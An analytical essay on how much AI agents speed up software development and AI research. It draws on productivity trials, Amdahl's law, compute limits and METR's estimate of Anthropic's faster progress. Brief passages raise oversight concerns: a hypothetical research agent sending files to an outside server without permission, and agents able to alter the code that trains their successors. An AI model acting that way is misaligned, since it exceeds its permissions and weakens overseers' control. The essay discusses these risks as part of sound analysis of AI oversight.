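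Reliability is largely a property of the model and its scaffold, and laboratories are working on both, so it doesn't fit very well among the barriers that Narayanan says no model release will remove. If the next few models were much more dependable, many companies could stop checking everything, and the reorganisation would become easier. The factory comparison is also limited, because an agent can write some of the software that connects it to the old accounts program, whereas an electric motor couldn't help to redesign the factory.

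### Software companies as a test

Software companies have many of the advantages that are supposed to make laboratories special, including digital work, automatic tests and expert users. If these advantages matter, AI should help software developers much more than it helps furniture makers.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether AI makes developers more productive. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. A random subset got a tool that suggested code as they typed, and those who used it completed about 26% more tasks, though the standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI.

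Random assignment stops the keenest or fastest developers from ending up mostly on one side of the comparison. But a trial only shows how particular tools affected particular people doing particular work, and the tools in the 2025 trial are old. By autumn 2026, METR was crediting AI with most of a rough doubling in the rate at which Anthropic's models improve. That estimate covers a whole company's progress, so it doesn't show how the developers in the trial would do now.

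*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review before they are added to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen to 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

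Some of that increase might have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect would be 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25 times the output. Their main estimate was that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as developers used it more.

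The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare each developer only with people who hadn't yet started using AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so some may have changed how they worked at the same time. But the typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so they didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

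Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the share of pull requests with a written human review fell from about 39% to 21%.

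People probably commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share that got a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later about 310, so the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number without one roughly quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

The study found no sudden collapse in quality, since developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, but it could easily have missed slower damage. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that code became 35% to 43% more complex in open-source projects that adopted coding agents. Among these projects, those new to AI made 36% more commits (saved sets of code changes), while those that had already used AI in their editors made only about 3% more, which might be due to chance. Laboratory researchers have used AI for years,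 so they may get less from each new tool than a company that is just starting to use AI.

On the other hand, output at the software company in He and colleagues' study rose 44% in projects created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the true increase might be zero. Anthropic is about five years old, so little of its code can be as old as the software company's core product, which dates from 2012.

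### From more code to more software

A company can't sell a pull request, which is only a proposed change to code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now use it privately.

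The table gives their estimates for developers who use automatic code suggestions, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone:

| What they measured | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a finished version of the software for people to use. The first row would impress investors, but the last row is closer to what a customer would notice.

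The tools weren't assigned at random, so developers might have adopted them just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and checked that the same method didn't find similar effects for coding tools without AI. A busy period is also a weaker explanation for the pattern across the table than for any single number, because it would presumably have raised releases as well.

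They explain the pattern with complementary inputs, which need each other, so that adding more of one soon stops helping. Code is not much use until somebody has reviewed it and prepared it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and the human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. At a single stage of production, if both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, this gives

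output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With unlimited code and no extra human effort, the first term disappears and output rises to only 1.26 times its original level.

Narayanan has a similar explanation. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the company can take responsibility for. He thinks writing and fixing code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If that third took no time, a project would still take two thirds as long as before.

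Customers are another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the apps are poor, or people haven't found them yet. Counts of AI-written code don't show which explanation is right. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but warns that this activity doesn't show how much usable software anyone produced.

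Some of these limits don't apply to a laboratory's research code. If an agent writes a program to test one idea, the program may run once and never need a manual, a support team or a customer, because the laboratory needs only the result. Demirer and colleagues also couldn't observe software that companies use only internally, which includes most of what a laboratory's researchers write. So for quick experiments, the drop from 2.8 times as many commits to 1.3 times as many releases probably understates how useful AI is.

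It is a better guide to the code behind a large training run, which has to keep working for months, has many people depending on it, and can waste a lot of money if it contains a subtle mistake. A laboratory also needs people to interpret experiments, and it can't add experienced researchers as easily as it can add agents. The evidence from software companies therefore partly supports both positions. Their digital work and expert users seem to make AI more useful than it is in most offices, but much of the extra output still has to wait for a person.

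### Permission inside the laboratory

A laboratory doesn't need an outside auditor to approve its agents, but somebody inside has to decide what the agents may do. Some of these decisions happen without much deliberation. For example, if reviewers can't keep up, accepting unread code gradually becomes normal.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of this in the public code of AI developers, including 1,278 projects from 179 prominent developers. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's name for what seem to be people running many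 agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Public code may not resemble a laboratory's private code, where the most valuable work is. Still, these figures suggest that most people in AI development haven't stopped checking, though some of the most prolific largely have. That could speed up their work considerably, at least until a mistake gets through.

Clark compares delegating to AI with delegating to a person. In both cases, you have to trust their skill and trust them to work independently in the way you intend. A better model may deserve more trust in its skill, but that doesn't automatically justify more trust that it will work as intended. This second kind of trust matters more in a laboratory than at the furniture maker. An invoice agent that ignores its instructions might pay the wrong supplier, whereas a research agent might be able to change the code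 that trains its successor.

A laboratory can also take permission away. Suppose a research agent sends files to an outside server that it has no permission to use, and the laboratory stops all similar agents for two weeks while it improves its security. If agents normally double a team's speed, one such pause in half a year reduces the team's output for that period by about 4%. The team works 24 weeks at double speed and two at normal speed, which produces as much as 50 weeks without agents. With no pause, it would have produced as much as 52.

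New rules after the pause could reduce the team's output much more than the pause itself. If a researcher had to approve every outside connection, and the speed-up fell from 2 times to 1.5 times, the team would lose a quarter of its output for as long as the rule lasted. The pause would also do more damage if researchers had become so dependent on agents that they couldn't work at their old speed without them. A laboratory has a strong reason to restart quickly, because its competitors may still be running their agents, but this pressure could also make it restart before it has fixed the problem.

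Competition for computing power is a more ordinary source of delay. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay that expects research automation to arrive soon, describes a brilliant researcher with many automated junior researchers who could test countless variations of her ideas. If computing power is still scarce, the laboratory has to choose between her project and everyone else's, which involves bureaucracy and office politics. According to the essay, this allocation process is much harder to automate than coding.

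More agents could even make choosing which experiments to run harder. If people propose ten large experiments a month and the cluster has room for five, a committee can discuss each one properly. If agents help them propose a hundred, the committee has to read ten times as much to fill the same five places. It could ask an AI for a shortlist, but it would need to trust the AI's judgement about which experiments matter, and the shadow evaluations give little reason to do that yet. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that executives tend to be more aware of delays like these than researchers, who mostly see their own part of the work.

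A laboratory can change many of its internal rules much faster than the furniture maker can get agreement from its bank, auditor and software supplier. For example, it could give agents a fixed share of the cluster to use without asking, and keep committee meetings for the largest runs. Agents could then run small experiments with almost no wait for permission, but people would still have to agree on a training run that occupied most of the cluster for months.

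## Whether automated tasks make AI progress faster

With AI, the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote 17 times as much code but released only 1.3 times as much software. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent of a release is a better model. If laboratories follow the same pattern as software companies, they should have far more activity but only somewhat faster progress.

### How much work the agents do

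The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and some of the remaining lines came from programs that generate code automatically. But the share doesn't measure how much time the company saved. If an engineer explained every function to Claude in detail, all the lines would count as Claude's, even though she saved little more than the typing.

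Engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on it, so Claude didn't save that much work.

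Anthropic's employees believe AI has made them much more productive. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model estimated an average gain of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The later figures come from informal polls and interviews. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below four times, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

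The claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research refers to level 4 of the scale from 0 to 5, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic calculated the share from internal records, including Slack messages, and that the share was under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and if they miss an agent's mistakes, they may also underestimate how much a person had to correct. Even a perfect rating would only measure who does the work, and an agent can lead a task that doesn't improve the next model.

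OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. But people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam interprets OpenAI's chart of these results pessimistically. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of the year, the models succeeded on 80% of tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and that the result for July alone was much the same. Based on benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that success rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

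He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's researchers give agents different tasks than METR does. The line could also stay flat while models improve, because people give better models more ambitious work, and the models may then fail as often as before. An agent that needs help can still save time: if a researcher spends 45 minutes correcting its work on a task that would have taken six hours, the researcher saves more than five hours. Naam's figure is good evidence that agents can't yet do a long chain of research tasks alone, but weak evidence about how much faster people work with them.

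### How fast the models improve

Outsiders have one detailed estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work with Anthropic's data for eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews. The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

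Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less adapted to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of that report, and considered it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)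 also concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Since the estimate was already close to two, the change from "not yet" to "yes" within a few months needn't reflect a sudden jump.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that the rest didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. If that guess is right, a pace of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

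| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
| Output as staff estimate it, March 2026 | 4 | Working without AI |
| Productivity as users of the best internal model estimate it, autumn 2026 | 12 | Working without AI |
| Rise in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| The same, counting only AI's contribution | 1.6 | The pace without that contribution |

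So the laboratory, like the software companies, had a large gain in activity and a much smaller one in results. Timing explains some of the gap, because a model that finished training in October depends on research from the months before, when staff reported smaller gains.

But a small multiple in the last rows matters more than it would for a software company, because AI research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and laboratories have had to keep adding people and chips to maintain their pace. Nearly doubling that pace is a major change, and some well-informed people didn't expect it. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to thezvi.

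### What Amdahl's law implies

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, explains how a huge speed-up of some tasks can become a modest speed-up of the whole. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. The 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never go more than 5 times as fast.

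In this formula, p is a share of the original time, which none of the laboratories' percentages measure. If writing code takes up 40% of a project's time and Claude writes 80% of the code instantly, the project takes 32% less time and goes about 1.5 times as fast.

By the same formula, if AI made part of the research 12 times as fast and the whole twice as fast, that part must have originally taken about 55% of the time. A twelvefold gain on part of the work is therefore consistent with a doubling overall. In that case, even infinitely fast agents would make the whole only 2.2 times as fast, unless they took over some of the remaining 45%.

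At Anthropic, the rest includes human code review, which the company names as a new bottleneck. Its employees also come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so choosing among them now matters more. Claude isn't ready to make those choices. Its score of 64% on picking the next step in a research session came from 129 moments that Anthropic selected because the researcher had gone off course. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, a separate Claude judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A laboratory that always followed Claude would avoid some mistakes but might also lose many good decisions.

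The limit of 2.2 from Amdahl's law would apply only if the work kept its old form, but a laboratory can reorganise it. An automatic reviewer can check every change to the code and send only the doubtful ones to a person. A researcher can supervise another project while waiting a week for a training run, so the wait delays one result but has less effect on the total number of results. Some of the remaining tasks may also turn out to be unnecessary.

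### When computing power runs short

Agents need chips, however well a laboratory organises its work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

Research labour and computing power are complementary inputs, like the code and the human effort in Demirer and colleagues' study. If both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula gives

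research output = (½ × labour^r + ½ × computing^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for software. If σ is below 1 and the laboratory gets no more chips, even unlimited labour can't raise output above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its original level.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
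|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett use 0.7 in the Epoch AI essay about automating research, and conclude that runaway software improvement on a fixed stock of chips would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. But they took the number from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, and say they know of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to produce one from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

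This uncertainty about σ matters much less for the near future than for the distant one. With ten times the labour, output rises by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 across the whole table. With unlimited labour, it either doubles or rises without limit, depending on σ. Knowing σ is therefore necessary for predicting an intelligence explosion or ruling one out, but not for forecasting the next year or two.

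The equal weights are also a guess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With weights of one third for labour and two thirds for computing, and σ still at 0.7, unlimited labour would multiply output by only 2.6.

Erdil and Barnett have some indirect evidence that computing power matters. Of the fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest improvement in software, each by a factor of three to four a year. They also argue that scientists have been automating their programming for decades, with better software libraries and lately with language models, without causing a dramatic acceleration. They made this second argument in March 2025, and METR's estimate has since weakened it.

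Chips may limit the use of new ideas as well as the search for them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In one extreme example they give, capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality or by training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 10, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 1,000 does not increase capability until the laboratory buys more chips.

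The limit is probably less strict than this, because abundant labour can save computing power. Agents can look for bugs before an expensive run begins, stop a run that is clearly failing, or rewrite the training code so that each experiment takes less time, as in Anthropic's test with the 52-fold speed-up. If experiments need half as much computing, the laboratory can run twice as many on the same cluster. These savings are limited, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

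The world's total supply of chips is also growing, by about 3.3 times a year. A laboratory that reached the limit of five would still do five years' research in one.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is probably the most direct evidence against the pessimistic rows of the table, but outsiders can't check it because, according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He says a full account of what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

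### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A better model helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

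The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a laboratory needs less computing to train an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because models gain roughly 6.5 points on the ECI whenever efficiency becomes 2.7 times as high. (The number 2.7 is e, the base of natural logarithms, and has no special significance here.)

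For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about the actual productivity gain. Their rough estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, but they expect the gain per point to be growing.

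How far the loop falls short depends mainly on how much one believes the staff. Naam thinks it would have to be five to ten times as strong. If productivity had risen by only 50% over the 16 points, the gain would be about 2.5% per point and the loop would be about six times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

Faster growth in algorithmic efficiency would reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would be more than enough. But research effort may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

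The average since early 2025 also matters less than the latest step. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity doubles about every five points. Anthropic's staff recently reported a gain with the best internal model that was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this would meet the threshold if fewer than five points separated the two models. But these are self-reports, and research needs more than labour. Still, repeating the poll with each new model and recording the model's score would be an easy way to see whether the loop is getting stronger.

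A loop too weak to sustain itself can still have a large effect. If each gain leads to another 60% as large, a first gain of 1 grows to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5 in total. So the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show that a runaway process has started.

Researchers disagree about how much automating AI research will speed up progress. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reports empirical evidence suggesting that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose newer analysis is summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel doubts AI's ability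 to learn on the job, but he has argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistent models went from unreliable addition to a famous unsolved problem within about three years. He expects a similar jump in AI research.

### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to building AI without causing a takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that friction reduces the gains from each round of self-improvement, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

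Some of the gain from automation is lost because the automated work is narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many changes work together. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after a model's basic training, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which a laboratory has to gain without damaging other abilities. He also recalls that "AutoML", software for finding better model designs automatically, caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed how he worked.

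Each additional agent also helps less than the one before. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done than one without any. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Agents built on similar models also tend to have similar ideas, as Wen and colleagues saw when their nine agents converged on a few approaches. People also still decide who gets the most expensive computing time. Lambert doesn't think this slows progress much, but he expects people to keep making these decisions however good the models get.

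He grants that 2026 would feel like a huge step, because agents are speeding up engineering and letting laboratories run more experiments on the same chips. His view is therefore compatible with a single rise in the pace, like the one METR measured. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the new rate, he will have been roughly right. A second doubling of that rate, without a matching jump in staff or computing power, would be hard to explain as lossy self-improvement.

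Cunningham and colleagues describe how such spurts could end. Suppose two processes each account for half of a laboratory's computing costs, and agents make the first a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the second. Total costs fall to 50.5% of their original level, so the laboratory becomes about twice as efficient. Further work on the first process would save almost nothing. Agents are likely to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model. Progress could therefore accelerate for a year, then slow until agents learned to improve the second process.

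### Faster research without better bookkeeping

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for the loop to sustain itself. AI could therefore keep getting better at training AI while agents for ordinary office work improved at their old pace or more slowly.

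*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. For many jobs, the data don't exist. Automated researchers couldn't simply build simulations instead, because they couldn't tell what counts as success in work they don't yet understand.

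That argument would be much weaker if narrow research led to a model that could learn a new job from a few examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, since an AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns this way. But they think it plausible that agents will stay less effective at major breakthroughs of this kind than at steady improvements, and they expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first.

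Ordinary companies can still affect the pace of research through what they pay for AI. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for experiments and for training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress continues to require more computing power, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow it. A furniture maker that cancels its invoice agent therefore takes a little money away from the next training run, although for now investors cover most of the cost.
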